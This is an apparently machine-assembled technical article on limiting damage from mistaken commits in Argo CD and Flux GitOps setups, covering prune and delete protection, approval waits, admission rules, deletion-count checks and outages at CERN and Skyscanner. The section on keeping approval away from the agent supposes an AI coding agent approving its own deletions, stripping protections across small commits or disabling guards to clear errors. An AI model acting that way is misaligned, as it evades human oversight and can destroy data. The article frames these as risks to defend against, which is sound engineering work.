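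*My Script Deleted Staging* (2026) describes a larger recovery. The author ran a script to clear a test cluster, but the script didn't specify a cluster, so kubectl used the one the author had selected earlier, which was staging. The script deleted Flux Kustomizations and other managed objects, and services went down. Flux automatically rebuilt everything from Git within about 10 minutes.

This worked partly because a Kustomization above the ones the script deleted presumably survived and recreated them. In the Flux outage of 29 June 2026, the root itself was gone, and a person had to apply it by hand. The staging script also didn't delete the persistent volumes, because the directories it processed didn't declare any. The account comes from one person and includes no log of the recovery, but 10 minutes is a believable time for Flux.

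The team found out on Monday from the cloud provider's audit logs. Self-healing can hide a mistake this way, and a faulty clean-up script that an agent runs every night could go unnoticed for weeks. In Argo CD, a team can look for repeated "Initiated automated sync" events that name the same commit, since normally only self-healing causes them.

### When Git is wrong

Now suppose an agent commits `replicas: 0` for the Deployment `web`, and the website goes down. An engineer gets the alert and tries the obvious fix:

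```
kubectl scale deployment web -n shop --replicas=3
```

Kubernetes starts three pods, but Git declares zero replicas, so Argo CD's self-healing removes them, probably before they can serve a customer. If the engineer immediately repeats the command, the backoff delays self-healing, so the second attempt lasts about 2 seconds and the third about 6.

Flux may leave the fix in place for much longer, which can be worse because the engineer sees the website working and goes back to bed. Up to 10 minutes later, Flux scales the Deployment to zero again. With an hourly interval, the second outage may look unrelated to the first.

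In Argo CD without self-healing, a manual fix lasts until the next commit. According to the Argo CD documentation, an Application with several sources can also lose a manual change when only one of its sources changes. The documentation recommends turning off auto-sync in that case.

Correcting the value in Git avoids the conflict. The engineer can still scale the Deployment by hand to get the website back sooner, but only after suspending the controller.

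Argo CD's rollback function, which redeploys an earlier version from the Application's history, isn't available while auto-sync is on. Without this restriction, auto-sync would detect that the newest commit wasn't running and deploy it again. An engineer can turn off auto-sync and then roll back, but has to correct Git before turning auto-sync on again. Otherwise Argo CD will redeploy the bad commit even if self-healing is off, because the most recent sync was to the older commit and Argo CD treats the bad commit as one it still has to apply.

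### Two controllers and one field

Sometimes the value in Git is wrong because another program is supposed to set it. *When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026) describes a production service that the autoscaler KEDA scaled to zero whenever it was idle. The manifest declared one replica, so Argo CD's self-healing started a pod again. After a few idle minutes, KEDA removed it, and the cycle repeated every six minutes.

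Every pod had a new name and a restart count of zero, so Kubernetes was replacing pods rather than restarting a failed one, although the application's logs looked like those of a program that kept crashing. Argo CD's backoff waits at most five minutes, so it wouldn't have slowed the loop.

The team had already written the correct fix, an `ignoreDifferences` rule that tells Argo CD to disregard changes to `/spec/replicas`. The rule was in Git but not in the cluster, because it belonged to the Application object, which someone had applied by hand and nothing kept in sync with Git. The team added the rule to the live Application and created a parent Application to apply such changes in future. They also set KEDA's minimum to one replica, mainly so that the first customer after a quiet period wouldn't have to wait for a pod to start.

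The rule affects how Argo CD compares the two states, so a sync that starts for another reason may still write the replica count from Git. The author suggests testing the option `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` for this case. An agent could cause the same loop in the shop by adding a replica count to a Deployment that an autoscaler controls.

### Restoring a pruned object from a backup

Suppose an agent removes `database-claim.yaml`, the controller prunes `db-data`, and Kubernetes deletes the disk. The team restores the claim and its contents with Velero, a backup program for Kubernetes. The restored claim has the same name and tracking metadata as before, but its manifest is still missing from Git, so the controller might delete it again.

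Argo CD will do so if both pruning and self-healing are on. Its documentation doesn't describe the case, but the behavior is fairly clear from the source code. The annotation on the claim names the Application `shop`, and the commit has no manifest for it, so Argo CD marks the claim for pruning and the Application as OutOfSync. Self-healing then syncs the same commit again with pruning on.

| Settings | What happens to the restored claim while Git lacks the file |
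|---|---|
| Argo CD with pruning and self-healing | Argo CD requests its deletion, usually within seconds |
| Argo CD with pruning but not self-healing | It stays until the next commit triggers a sync |
| Argo CD without pruning | It stays, and the Application remains OutOfSync |
| Flux with `prune: true` | It should stay |

The case in the second row is the most deceptive because the database works again, and everyone may think the incident is over until a colleague pushes an unrelated change.

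Flux should behave differently because it prunes only what is in its inventory. Once Flux has pruned the claim, the claim is no longer in the inventory, and restoring it from a backup doesn't add it back to the inventory. This is an inference from Flux's description of the inventory, so a team should test it on a disposable object before relying on it.

Red Hat recorded a related failure in OpenShift GitOps, its version of Argo CD. Backup software made snapshots of volumes, and the snapshots inherited the volumes' tracking label. Argo CD could prune the snapshots during the backup because no manifest declared them, and the backup failed.

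Tracking by annotation should prevent that failure, since Argo CD doesn't prune an object whose annotation was copied from another one. Argo CD can still prune a claim that Velero restores under its old name in its old Namespace, because the annotation still matches that claim. Tracking by annotation does help if the team first restores the claim to another Namespace, such as `shop-restore`, and checks the data there.

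Putting the manifest back first causes the opposite problem, because the controller creates an empty claim before Velero can restore the full one. *Restore PVC data with GitOps*, a procedure from the Kubernetes platform company Stakater, therefore starts by turning off self-healing. The team then stops the database, deletes the existing claim and lets Velero recreate it from the backup. In Stakater's *velero restore with gitops*, the team next restarts the database, checks that the data exists, and turns self-healing back on.

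The procedure has two weaknesses. Turning off self-healing leaves auto-sync on, so a commit that arrives during the restore can still recreate the claim. And the command printed for restarting the database sets `--replicas 0`, so an agent that copied it exactly would keep the database stopped and prolong the outage.

### Suspending and resuming reconciliation

GitLab's instructions for Runway, its internal platform for running services, cover the basic emergency procedure. GitLab's *Incident Response* warns that Flux can undo ad hoc fixes during an incident. It tells engineers to suspend the Kustomization, change the cluster with a command such as `kubectl patch`, and resume Flux after the incident. It doesn't mention correcting Git before resuming, although Flux would otherwise reapply the bad value. With that step and a check of the stored data added, the sequence for the shop is:

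1. Suspend reconciliation. In Flux, the command is `flux suspend kustomization shop`. In Argo CD, turning off auto-sync stops self-healing too:

   ```
   kubectl patch application shop -n argocd --type merge \
     -p '{"spec":{"syncPolicy":{"automated":{"enabled":false}}}}'
   ```

2. Check the stored data with `kubectl get pvc -n shop` and `kubectl get pv`. If `db-data` is waiting for deletion, keep the database pod running and copy the data out. If the claim is gone but its volume remains, don't let anything create a new claim yet.
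3. Make urgent repairs in the cluster, such as scaling up `web` or restoring the claim from a backup.
4. Correct Git, usually by reverting the agent's commit. Make sure that the result also matches any manual repairs the team wants to keep.
5. Compare the corrected commit with the cluster, using `argocd app diff shop` or, from an up-to-date copy of the repository, `flux diff kustomization shop --path ./shop`. Look especially for objects that the controller would delete.
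6. Resume with `flux resume kustomization shop`, or run the Argo CD command again with `true` in place of `false`.

The comparison in step 5 is worth the extra minute. Red Hat's critical bug report *ACM 2.8.5 Re-enabling the ArgoCD after ACM restore on secondary Hub cluster* describes a system that managed whole clusters through Argo CD. After a restore from backup, re-enabling the Argo CD Application triggered a redeployment of every managed cluster.

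Suspending Argo CD or Flux doesn't stop other controllers. GitLab gives the example of the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which adjusts how much memory a pod gets and may interfere with a manual change. Turning off auto-sync also doesn't stop Argo CD from deleting an Application's workloads once deletion has begun, so Adevinta scaled its controller down to zero.

Flux can also pause a single object. If an engineer adds the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/reconcile: disabled` to the live Deployment `web`, Flux stops updating it and won't prune it, but keeps syncing the rest of the shop as normal. This is useful when one manifest has a wrong field. Someone has to remove the annotation afterwards, or the Deployment will miss every later update.

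### Why a suspension may not last

A parent object can undo the suspension if Git declares the setting. For example, if the manifest of the Kustomization `shop` contains `suspend: false`, the root Kustomization restores that value the next time it reconciles. Flux therefore advises leaving the field out when reconciliation should run. An agent that adds `suspend: false` to make the default explicit would break the emergency procedure without affecting normal operation. The same can happen in Argo CD if a self-healing parent applies a child manifest that contains `enabled: true`.

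According to Argo CD's documentation, changing the auto-sync field has no effect on an Application that an ApplicationSet generates. The ApplicationSet controller restores the value from its template. An engineer could run the command from step 1, see Kubernetes accept the change, and still have self-healing undo the next manual repair.

Argo CD supports temporary changes through `ignoreApplicationDifferences`, which tells the ApplicationSet controller to leave certain fields alone. The ApplicationSet would need this addition:

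```yaml
spec:
  ignoreApplicationDifferences:
  - jsonPointers:
    - /spec/syncPolicy
```

The team has to add this before an incident, or the first attempt to suspend an Application will fail. It also has a cost. Later changes to `syncPolicy` in the template should no longer reach existing Applications, so a team that turns off pruning there also has to turn it off in each of them. After suspending any Application or Kustomization, the engineer should wait a minute and read the setting back from the cluster before starting repairs:

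```
kubectl get application shop -n argocd -o jsonpath='{.spec.syncPolicy.automated}'
kubectl get kustomizations.kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io shop -n flux-system -o jsonpath='{.spec.suspend}'
```

A parent Kustomization with a long interval may restore the old value later than that. During a long incident, it is safer to suspend the parent as well.

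## Protecting individual resources from deletion

Suspending reconciliation helps only after somebody has noticed a mistake, but a team can add prune protection to an object in advance. The controller then keeps that object even if its manifest disappears. InfluxData adopted annotations that do this after its outage. The shop's volume claim `db-data` needs protection most, since Git can't restore its contents.

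### Prune options and Delete options

An agent's commit can remove the claim in two ways. If the agent deletes `database-claim.yaml`, a sync prunes the claim. If the agent renames the directory `apps/shop`, the ApplicationSet controller deletes the whole Application, and its workloads go with it. Argo CD has a Prune option for the first case and a Delete option for the second, and neither covers the other. A claim that should survive both needs both:

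```yaml
metadata:
  name: db-data
  namespace: shop
  annotations:
    argocd.argoproj.io/sync-options: Prune=false,Delete=false
```

The value `confirm` makes Argo CD wait for a person's approval before deleting the object, rather than keep it permanently. Flux has a single marker, `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/prune: disabled`, which can be a label or an annotation.

| Marker on the object | Its manifest disappears | Somebody deletes the Application or Kustomization | Introduced in |
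|---|---|---|---|
| `Prune=false` | The object stays | No protection | Before Argo CD 2.14 |
| `Prune=confirm` | The sync waits for approval | No protection | Argo CD 2.14 |
| `Delete=false` | No protection | The object stays | Before Argo CD 2.14 |
| `Delete=confirm` | No protection | The deletion waits for approval | Argo CD 2.14 |
| Flux's `prune: disabled` | The object stays | The object should stay | Not an Argo CD option |

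The last row uses "should" because the Flux documentation describes both events as garbage collection and the marker as a way to disable it, but doesn't address the second case separately.

nastacio gives 2.14 as the version for both `confirm` options, and NewReleases, a site that reposts changelogs, lists "application resource deletion protection" among the features of 2.14.0. An older Argo CD ignores `confirm` and deletes the object. For `Delete=confirm`, 2.14.10 is a safer minimum, because Argo CD's *argoproj/argo-cd v2.14.10* includes a fix to "respect delete confirmation for argocd app deletion".

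A team can also set either option for a whole Application in `syncPolicy.syncOptions`. The changelog in *chore(deps): update dependency argoproj/argo-cd to v3.4.1* lists this as a new feature. An annotation on an object overrides the Application-wide setting.

`Prune=false` in that list protects an object during both automatic syncs and syncs that people start. The `prune: false` setting under `automated` is easy to confuse with it, but only stops auto-sync from pruning, so a sync that a person starts with the prune option ticked still deletes the object. When an object is not pruned, the sync result shows "ignored (no prune)" if `Prune=false` protected it and "ignored (requires pruning)" if the `automated` setting did.

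### Where the controller reads the protection

Once the agent has deleted `database-claim.yaml`, the desired state no longer includes the claim, so the controller has to look for the annotation elsewhere. In its May 2026 source code, Argo CD reads the Prune option from the live object, or uses the Application's setting if the object doesn't have one. Flux must also read the live object, because its inventory records which objects it manages but not their annotations.

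As with moving a file, the annotation therefore has to reach the cluster before the manifest disappears. If the controller polls only after both commits, it prunes the claim. The same happens if auto-sync is off or the first sync fails. After adding protection, somebody should check the live object:

```
kubectl get pvc db-data -n shop -o jsonpath='{.metadata.annotations}'
```

A new object is protected from the start if its first manifest contains the annotation. An agent that adds a second database may well omit the annotation, leaving the database unprotected until a later commit adds it. The Application-wide setting would protect the database anyway, because it also covers objects without the annotation.

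Because the controller reads the annotation from the live object, the claim survives if an agent removes the annotation and the whole file in the same commit. The claim is deleted only if the agent first removes the annotation, a sync applies that change, and the agent then deletes the file. An agent tidying up in several small commits could do this by accident.

Argo CD reads all of an object's sync options from one annotation. An agent asked to turn on `ServerSideApply=true` for the claim might replace the existing value instead of adding to it, which would remove both protections in what looks like a technical change.

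### Waiting for approval

Suppose `db-data` has `Prune=confirm`, and an agent's commit deletes its manifest and also updates the website to a version with a security fix. Argo CD starts the sync, finds that deleting the claim needs approval, and stops before it deletes or applies anything in that wave, which is a numbered group of objects that Argo CD handles together. All objects are in the same wave unless the team assigns numbers, so the security fix also waits until someone approves the deletion.

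`PruneLast=true` should avoid this delay. It moves pruning to a final wave after the other objects are healthy, so only the deletion has to wait.

While it waits, the Application stays in the Syncing state, with a message that in this case would read:

```
waiting for pruning confirmation of /PersistentVolumeClaim/db-data
```

According to Argo CD's documentation, the approver can confirm pruning by pressing the "Confirm Pruning" button in the web interface, using the command line, or adding the annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/deletion-approved` to the Application with the current time as its value.

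This approval covers the whole sync. If the commit also removed the Namespace and both objects need confirmation, the message shows only one of them, followed by "and 1 more resources". An approver who recognises an obsolete claim could press the button and delete the Namespace as well. Reading the full list of objects marked for pruning before approving is safer.

The approval doesn't carry over to later syncs, because Argo CD compares its timestamp with the sync's start time. The check appears to accept any later time, though, so an approval dated 2099 would probably cover every sync until then. A commit shouldn't be able to add the approval annotation to an Application.

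A revert alone doesn't cancel the waiting deletion. The sync remembers the commit it started with, and auto-sync doesn't start on a newer commit while another operation is in progress. A colleague may revert the agent's commit, see the correct file in Git and press the button to clear what looks like a stuck sync. Argo CD then prunes the claim. The right response is to end the sync first:

```
argocd app terminate-op shop
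```

Auto-sync doesn't try the same commit again after that, so there is time to push the revert.

Leaving a request for approval unanswered for long is unsafe, because self-healing is also on hold during a sync. Argo CD ends a waiting sync by itself only if an administrator has set a time limit. Without one, an unanswered request can leave an Application syncing forever. Red Hat's *Timing out failed sync and retrying with newer commits in OpenShift GitOps* records a request for such a limit, made because a misconfigured resource could have the same effect.

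If somebody deletes the Application `shop` and one of its objects has `Delete=confirm`, Argo CD deletes none of the Application's objects until someone approves. The website and database keep running but no longer receive updates, because auto-sync doesn't run on an Application waiting for deletion. Kubernetes can't cancel that deletion. If it was a mistake, the team can remove the Application's finalizers, as Adevinta did, and create the Application again to take over the running objects.

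### What the design proposal intended

The `confirm` options come from *Neat Enhancement Idea*, a design proposal by alexmt (2020). The title is a template's placeholder, and the date may be one too. The proposal reports that Argo CD had deleted resources because of corrupted data in Redis (the store it uses as a cache), user errors, and a bug in automation built on top of it. It concludes that some deletions are too harmful to leave to any automatic process. Its examples are production Namespaces and the app-of-apps pattern when Argo CD manages itself.

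`Prune=false` already existed, but it prevented teams from fully automating workflows that include deletions. With `confirm`, the deletion stays in the normal workflow and a person only has to approve it.

In the proposal, each object needed its own approval, with a second button to approve them all. The documented version uses one approval for the whole Application, which is quicker but doesn't make the approver look at the claim and the Namespace separately. The proposal lists no risks, although it compares waiting for approval to waiting for an object to become healthy, which can block a sync indefinitely.

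### Keeping approval away from the agent

One of alexmt's reasons for making approval an action in Argo CD was that administrators could use its existing access rules to decide who may approve. This matters more when an agent writes the commits. An agent that deleted the claim because it misread the repository would probably approve the deletion for the same reason. It might also see the waiting sync as an obstacle to finishing its task.

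An agent that only has Git access can't press the button, but it may not need to. If it can push to `main`, it can remove the annotation in one commit and the file in a later one. If it can edit the Application's manifest, it can change the default there or add the approval annotation. A team should therefore keep two permissions from the committing agent:

- Approval, by giving it no right to change Application objects, either directly or through Git.
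- Removal of protection, by making a person from another team review any commit that does this.

The pull request check that compares the rendered manifests can enforce the second rule if it also fails when a protected object loses its annotation. The agent must not be able to edit the check.

A team can also add the annotation to the live object by hand and leave it out of Git. Argo CD normally doesn't remove annotations that it didn't add, so deleting a line in the repository wouldn't remove the annotation. However, a manifest that sets the same annotation to another value would overwrite it, and a recreated claim would start without it. For most teams, the annotation belongs in Git with a review rule.

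### Deletions that the annotations don't stop

nastacio calls the Delete option the "strongest safeguard" and says that it fully blocks deletion. This is true only when Argo CD is deleting the object as part of an Application. Someone with kubectl access can still delete a protected claim directly.

An unprotected Namespace is the most serious gap. If an agent deletes `namespace.yaml`, Kubernetes also deletes the StatefulSet `db` and its claim once Argo CD prunes the Namespace, even if both have `Prune=false,Delete=false`. The Namespace needs the same protection as the most valuable object inside it, and Argo CD's documentation uses Namespaces as the example for both `confirm` options.

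For a new Application, the team can leave the Namespace out of the repository and set `CreateNamespace=true`. Argo CD then creates the Namespace if it is missing but normally doesn't track it, so it can't prune it later. Switching an existing Application to this method is risky, because the commit that removes `namespace.yaml` causes Argo CD to delete the Namespace unless the live Namespace already has `Prune=false`.

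A smaller gap is that `Prune=false` doesn't prevent replacement. With the annotation value `Force=true,Replace=true`, Argo CD deletes and recreates an object at each sync. This isn't pruning, because the manifest is still in Git. The option suits short-lived Jobs, but if it were set on `db-data`, Argo CD would request the claim's deletion. A pull request check should reject the option on anything that holds data.

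Protecting only part of a group of objects can also cause an outage. If the PersistentVolumeClaim survives but the StatefulSet is deleted, the data is safe but the database is down. Even if the database is still running, the website can't reach it once the Service `db` is deleted.

### Leftover objects and permanent OutOfSync

A protected object that nobody wants any more stays in the cluster, without updates, until a person removes it. In Argo CD, the Application also stays OutOfSync. After a month, people will probably have stopped looking at that warning and may miss a new problem in the same Application. Argo CD's documentation suggests combining protection with compare options, one of which excludes leftover objects from the sync status. The dashboard then looks normal, but nobody notices the next time that object's manifest is removed by mistake. It is better to use this option only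 for leftovers that someone has checked.

Argo CD's source code suggests that, when self-healing is on, the leftover object also causes repeated syncs, because the Application is still OutOfSync after each one. These syncs are harmless, but they fill the event log that a team might search for real self-healing events.

The choice between `false` and `confirm` depends on how often the team deletes such objects. `Prune=false` is better for the shop's only database, because a mistaken commit then neither deletes the claim nor holds up the website's updates. `Prune=confirm` suits objects that the team removes regularly but wants to check first, as long as somebody gets an alert and answers it.

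### Retained volumes

Protection against Namespace deletion has to come from outside the Namespace. A persistent volume does not belong to any Namespace, so it can outlive the claim and everything else in `shop` if its reclaim policy is Retain. The team can change the policy on an existing volume:

```
kubectl patch pv <volume> -p '{"spec":{"persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy":"Retain"}}'
```

Changing the reclaim policy in a storage class affects only volumes created later, so a team that relies on the class alone may leave data on existing volumes unprotected.

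The database still goes down under the `Retain` reclaim policy, and somebody has to connect the old volume to a new claim. `Retain` also leaves behind disks that cost money and may contain customer records, so the team needs a routine for deleting them.

### CERN's Drupal outage

*When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes an outage after which CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, had to rely on retained volumes. A team of five ran about 8,000 websites and applications on four production clusters. At 14:44 the team pushed a commit that should only have disabled one version of Drupal, a program for managing website content. The first alerts arrived six minutes later.

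The cause was a bug in the deployment tool, not GitOps pruning. The bug, introduced just before the push, had connected an operator in the production cluster to the staging environment. The operator (a controller for custom object types) managed the life cycle of projects, which are Namespaces with extra settings, and had permission to delete them. It presumably found no record of the production projects in staging and treated them as obsolete. CERN had safeguards for an invalid state, such as no response, but not for a valid response from the wrong environment.

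Prune protection would not have stopped this operator, because the operator wasn't Argo CD or Flux. The retained volumes still helped, because a reclaim policy applies no matter which program deletes the volume claim.

The team restored the previous configuration at 15:23 and disabled the operators two minutes later, but the deleted objects didn't come back by themselves. The team didn't understand the full scale of the incident until 16:40. The main site, home.cern, was online again at 21:00, and the team recovered the remaining cluster resources by 16:00 the next day, about 25 hours after the push.

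Velero backups supplied the deleted Kubernetes objects. To reconnect the data, the team removed the old claim's UID and resource version from each volume. For the shop, the command would be:

```
kubectl patch pv <volume> --type json -p '[
  {"op":"remove","path":"/spec/claimRef/uid"},
  {"op":"remove","path":"/spec/claimRef/resourceVersion"}
]'
```

The volume still references `db-data` in the Namespace `shop`, so a new claim with that name can use it. The team should run this command before restoring the manifest in Git, or the controller may create an empty volume first.

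CERN's version of the command also removed an annotation with a deletion timestamp, which suggests that the retained volumes were due to be deleted after a delay. Barros and Henschel recommend a grace period of one week to three months before final deletion, which limits the cost of Retain and still gives people time to notice a mistake.

### Admission rules

Kubernetes can also refuse a deletion before it starts. Every request to change the cluster passes through admission control, where an administrator can add rules. Since version 1.30, the built-in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has been a stable feature. This one stops Argo CD from deleting any Namespace or claim in the cluster:

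```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-gitops-deletion
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "persistentvolumeclaims"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username !=
      'system:serviceaccount:argocd:argocd-application-controller'
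    message: Argo CD may not delete Namespaces or claims.
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-gitops-deletion
spec:
  policyName: no-gitops-deletion
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

This account name applies to a standard installation where Argo CD manages its own cluster, so a team should check the name and test the rule on an empty Namespace. In Flux, the account is usually `system:serviceaccount:flux-system:kustomize-controller`.

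Ordinary Kubernetes permissions could also prevent these deletions, but they can only grant rights, so an administrator would have to list every other resource type that Argo CD may delete. With the admission rule, the administrator lists only the two protected types.

A refused deletion makes the sync fail, which triggers alerts that a successful prune doesn't. The failure also stops the other changes in the same wave, so the rule works best as a backstop behind `Prune=false`. The rule protects only the resource types it lists. If an agent's commit causes the whole Application to be deleted, Argo CD can still delete the Deployment and the StatefulSet, so the settings on the parent objects are also necessary.

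An agent that can edit the shop directory can remove an annotation from a manifest there, but it can't remove this rule as long as the rule is in a repository that the agent can't change.

### Backups

Retained volumes and admission rules don't prevent damage to the data itself, such as when an agent's change starts a program that empties the orders table. Recovering the data then requires an earlier copy, which should be kept outside the cluster in storage that neither the agent nor the controller has permission to delete from.

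A backup also has to cover everything the application depends on. CERN's websites used databases outside the cluster, so restoring the Kubernetes objects and volumes wasn't enough. The team began the second day by preparing and testing a procedure for restoring all the sites, and later that day it asked the database team for help. The shop could test its own procedure in advance by restoring its database to a separate Namespace every few months and checking that the latest orders are there.

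## Stopping empty and unusually large deletions

Prune protection and admission rules only cover objects and types that somebody listed in advance. A team can also reject a commit based on how much it would delete. The extreme case is a commit that leaves the controller with no objects.

### How an empty rendering deletes everything

A template that loops over an empty list can produce an empty file, which is valid YAML and passes a syntax check. If pruning is on and the whole rendered output is empty, the controller deletes every object it manages that nobody has protected.

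Other Kubernetes software can make the same mistake. Slides from a 2022 USENIX conference describe an operator that searched for Services by a label made from a load balancer's name. Kubernetes' standard library limits such names to 63 characters, but the company's own library allowed 127. A longer name apparently produced an empty search condition, which the standard library treats as matching everything, and the operator deleted all the Services.

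### Argo CD's allowEmpty setting

Argo CD's `allowEmpty` setting, next to `prune` in the Application, defaults to false, which prevents an automatic sync from deleting every object in the Application. According to Argo CD's source code, the controller checks the objects before it starts an automatic sync with pruning. If all of them need pruning, it skips the sync and records an error containing "auto-sync will wipe out all resources". The live objects keep running, and they match Git again once somebody reverts the commit.

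The guard applies only to auto-sync, so an engineer who sees the error and syncs manually with the prune option ticked would probably still delete everything. The guard also doesn't cover the list that an ApplicationSet generates, so it wouldn't have helped Adevinta, whose empty list removed whole Applications.

Its main limit is the word "every". One object that doesn't need pruning is enough to let the sync go ahead:

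| Objects before the commit | Objects after it | Objects to prune | Auto-sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 500 | Refused |
| 500 | 1 | 499 | Runs |
| 500 | 500, all with new names | 500 | Runs |

A one-line `namePrefix` change could produce the last row. All the old objects need pruning, but the guard doesn't apply because the new objects don't need it. A single ConfigMap outside the broken template would also keep the guard from applying.

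An agent might also set `allowEmpty: true` to clear the error. This command lists the Applications that have the guard switched off:

```
kubectl get applications -A -o json | jq -r '.items[]
  | select(.spec.syncPolicy.automated.allowEmpty == true) | .metadata.name'
```

### Flux and Config Sync

Flux's definition of garbage collection makes no exception for a revision with no objects, consistent with the comment in the Flux discussion thread that an empty path deletes everything. Teams should assume that Flux has no guard against this until they have tried an empty directory on a test cluster.

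Google's Config Sync does refuse, but for fewer types of object. According to Google Cloud's *Error reference*, it doesn't let a user remove all Namespaces or all cluster-wide objects in one commit. To remove them all, a user has to delete all but one in a first commit, wait for the sync, and delete the last one in a second. The guard has the same gap as Argo CD's, because the first commit can remove 499 out of 500 Namespaces.

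If Config Sync's admission webhook is on, a Namespace can get stuck while terminating, which suggests that some deletion begins before the refusal. To recover, the user has to disable Config Sync, wait for the cluster to settle, re-enable Config Sync and revert the commit.

Config Sync has another check that Argo CD and Flux users might copy. It rejects a commit that removes a custom resource definition while objects of that type are still in the repository. In the cert-manager example, this check would catch an agent that removed the definition for certificates but left the certificates, provided both were in the same repository.

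### Skyscanner's outage

On 24 August 2021, a mistake in one template deleted 478 services at the travel search company Skyscanner. The website and apps were down for four and a half hours, and full recovery in all regions took two more days. These figures come from iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a programming exercise that retells the outage and cites Skyscanner's post.

Somebody removed the `{{ }}` delimiters, which mark the part of a template that the software fills in, from a file at the top of Skyscanner's configuration tree. People there had described the change as having no effect. The desired state then contained no valid namespaces and no services, so Argo CD deleted the live services in every region. Skyscanner had divided its systems into "cells" to keep a failure within one region, but every cell read this file.

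Guy Templeton and Stuart Davidson later analysed the outage in a talk, *How a Couple of Characters and GitOps Brought Down Our Site*. According to Class Central's summary of the talk, GitOps made the outage worse at first but then sped up recovery. Both are plausible, since the controller that deletes objects everywhere can also recreate them everywhere once the file is correct.

iximiuz Labs presents `allowEmpty: false` as the lesson of the outage, but it may not have stopped it. Argo CD's documentation for version 1.8.7 already includes the setting, and the guard is on unless somebody turns it off. If Skyscanner was running version 1.8 or later with the default, Argo CD deleted the services despite the guard. Perhaps the company had an older version or had switched the guard off. Or perhaps the broken template removed the services but left some other object in each Application, which "no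 valid namespaces, no services" would allow. The exercise gives neither the version nor the settings, so the outage is weak evidence for the guard.

The exercise doesn't test Argo CD's setting either, because it uses a small shell script in place of Argo CD. The guard students add to this script is stricter than `allowEmpty`. It stops the script if the configuration lists fewer than three regions, or if the rendered output has fewer Services than regions.

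The fixed minimum of three is essential. If the list of regions is empty, the script calculates an expected count of zero and finds zero Services, so the comparison passes and only the minimum stops the deletion. An expected count is useful only if it comes from outside the commit under test. The minimum also goes out of date as the company adds regions. With four regions, a commit that loses one still leaves three, so the script deletes that region's Service.

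### Counting the deletions

The pull request check that compares the rendered manifests can also count what would disappear. Argo CD's guard has no number to adjust, and Argo CD's design proposal for the `confirm` options lists an automatic self-check on deletions as a non-goal. A team that wants a limit has to write the check itself. The rule can be short:

```
removed = objects in the old rendering − objects in the new rendering

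refuse if  removed contains more than 20 objects
       or  removed is more than 10% of the old rendering
       or  removed contains an object of a protected type
```

The script should ignore the API version when it matches objects, so that a version change doesn't count as a deletion. It should compare each Application separately, because a comparison of the whole repository would miss a file that moves from one Application to another. If either rendering fails, the script should refuse the commit.

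Protected types are those where a single deletion can do serious damage. They include Namespaces, custom resource definitions, PersistentVolumeClaims and StatefulSets, as well as objects that manage others, such as Applications, ApplicationSets and Kustomizations. This list supplements the annotations on individual objects and covers objects of these types even if their authors forgot the annotation.

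The limits of 20 objects and 10% are only examples. With these values, the percentage is the stricter limit for Applications with fewer than 200 objects, and the number is stricter above that. The shop has six objects, so deleting any one of them removes about 17% and needs approval. For an Application with 500 objects, the rule gives these results:

| Commit | Objects removed | Share | Result | Correct? |
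|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken template leaves one object | 499 | 99.8% | Refused | Yes |
| An agent drops one database claim | 1 | 0.2% | Refused, protected type | Yes |
| The team retires 30 Deployments and Services from an old trial | 30 | 6% | Refused | No, a false alarm |
| An agent drops the checkout page's Deployment and Service | 2 | 0.4% | Allowed | No, a miss |

A person can clear the false alarm in a few minutes by approving the list, but the deletion that the check misses takes down the checkout page. Adding Deployments to the protected types would catch that deletion, but the check would then also stop every routine removal of a Deployment, and people who approve such requests every day may stop reading them. Splitting the large Application is probably better. If the checkout page had its own Application with ten objects, losing two would be 20%, and the check would refuse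 the commit.

An agent that deletes objects in small steps can also stay under the limits. Three commits that each remove 20 unprotected objects would all pass, although together they remove 60. Comparing the new rendering with last week's as well as yesterday's would catch this. The check can't catch a wrong field value such as `replicas: 0`, because no object disappears.

Before turning the check on, a team can run it on a few months of old commits to see how many it would have refused. The team should also test that the check accepts a good configuration and refuses a saved copy of a broken one, as the iximiuz Labs exercise requires of its script.

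### What the source diff hides

The check has to compare renderings because the change in the source files, which reviewers normally see, may not show a deletion at all. Suppose the company generates the shop's manifests with Helm, a template program for Kubernetes, and an agent shortens the name of a setting:

```diff
-databaseEnabled: true
+dbEnabled: true
```

The template, in another file, still begins the database section with `{{ if .Values.databaseEnabled }}`. Helm treats the missing value as false and leaves the section out without an error. The rendered difference is much more alarming:

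```
- StatefulSet             shop/db
- Service                 shop/db
- PersistentVolumeClaim   shop/db-data
```

Even a rendered diff can understate the loss. Deleting a Namespace also deletes the objects inside it, but the diff doesn't show those that were never declared in Git. This is another reason to protect Namespaces from deletion.

### Where to run the check

The earliest place is the pull request. A script can render the agent's branch and `main` and compare the two lists without any access to the cluster. Alternatively, it can compare the branch with the live state:

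```
argocd app diff shop --revision <branch>
flux diff kustomization shop --path ./shop
```

The Flux command reads files from the directory where it runs, so the script has to check out the branch first. Comparing with the live state also reveals objects left over from earlier commits, which matters if the commit turns pruning on. But both commands need credentials, and the agent's branch must not be able to change the script that uses them. Both also report changed fields, so the script has to count missing objects instead of failing on any difference.

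Some teams commit the rendered manifests, often with one object per file, and point the controller at those. The controller then applies exactly what the reviewer saw. The diffs get longer, though, and a script has to confirm that the rendered files come from the sources, because an agent could edit the rendered files directly.

A check on pull requests doesn't run on a direct push to `main`. It can also pass two pull requests that remove 15 objects each but together exceed the limit. To cover both cases, the team can have the controller watch a separate branch, such as `deploy`. After each change to `main`, a script compares `main` with `deploy` and moves `deploy` forward only if the combined changes pass the check. The agent needs no write access to `deploy`.

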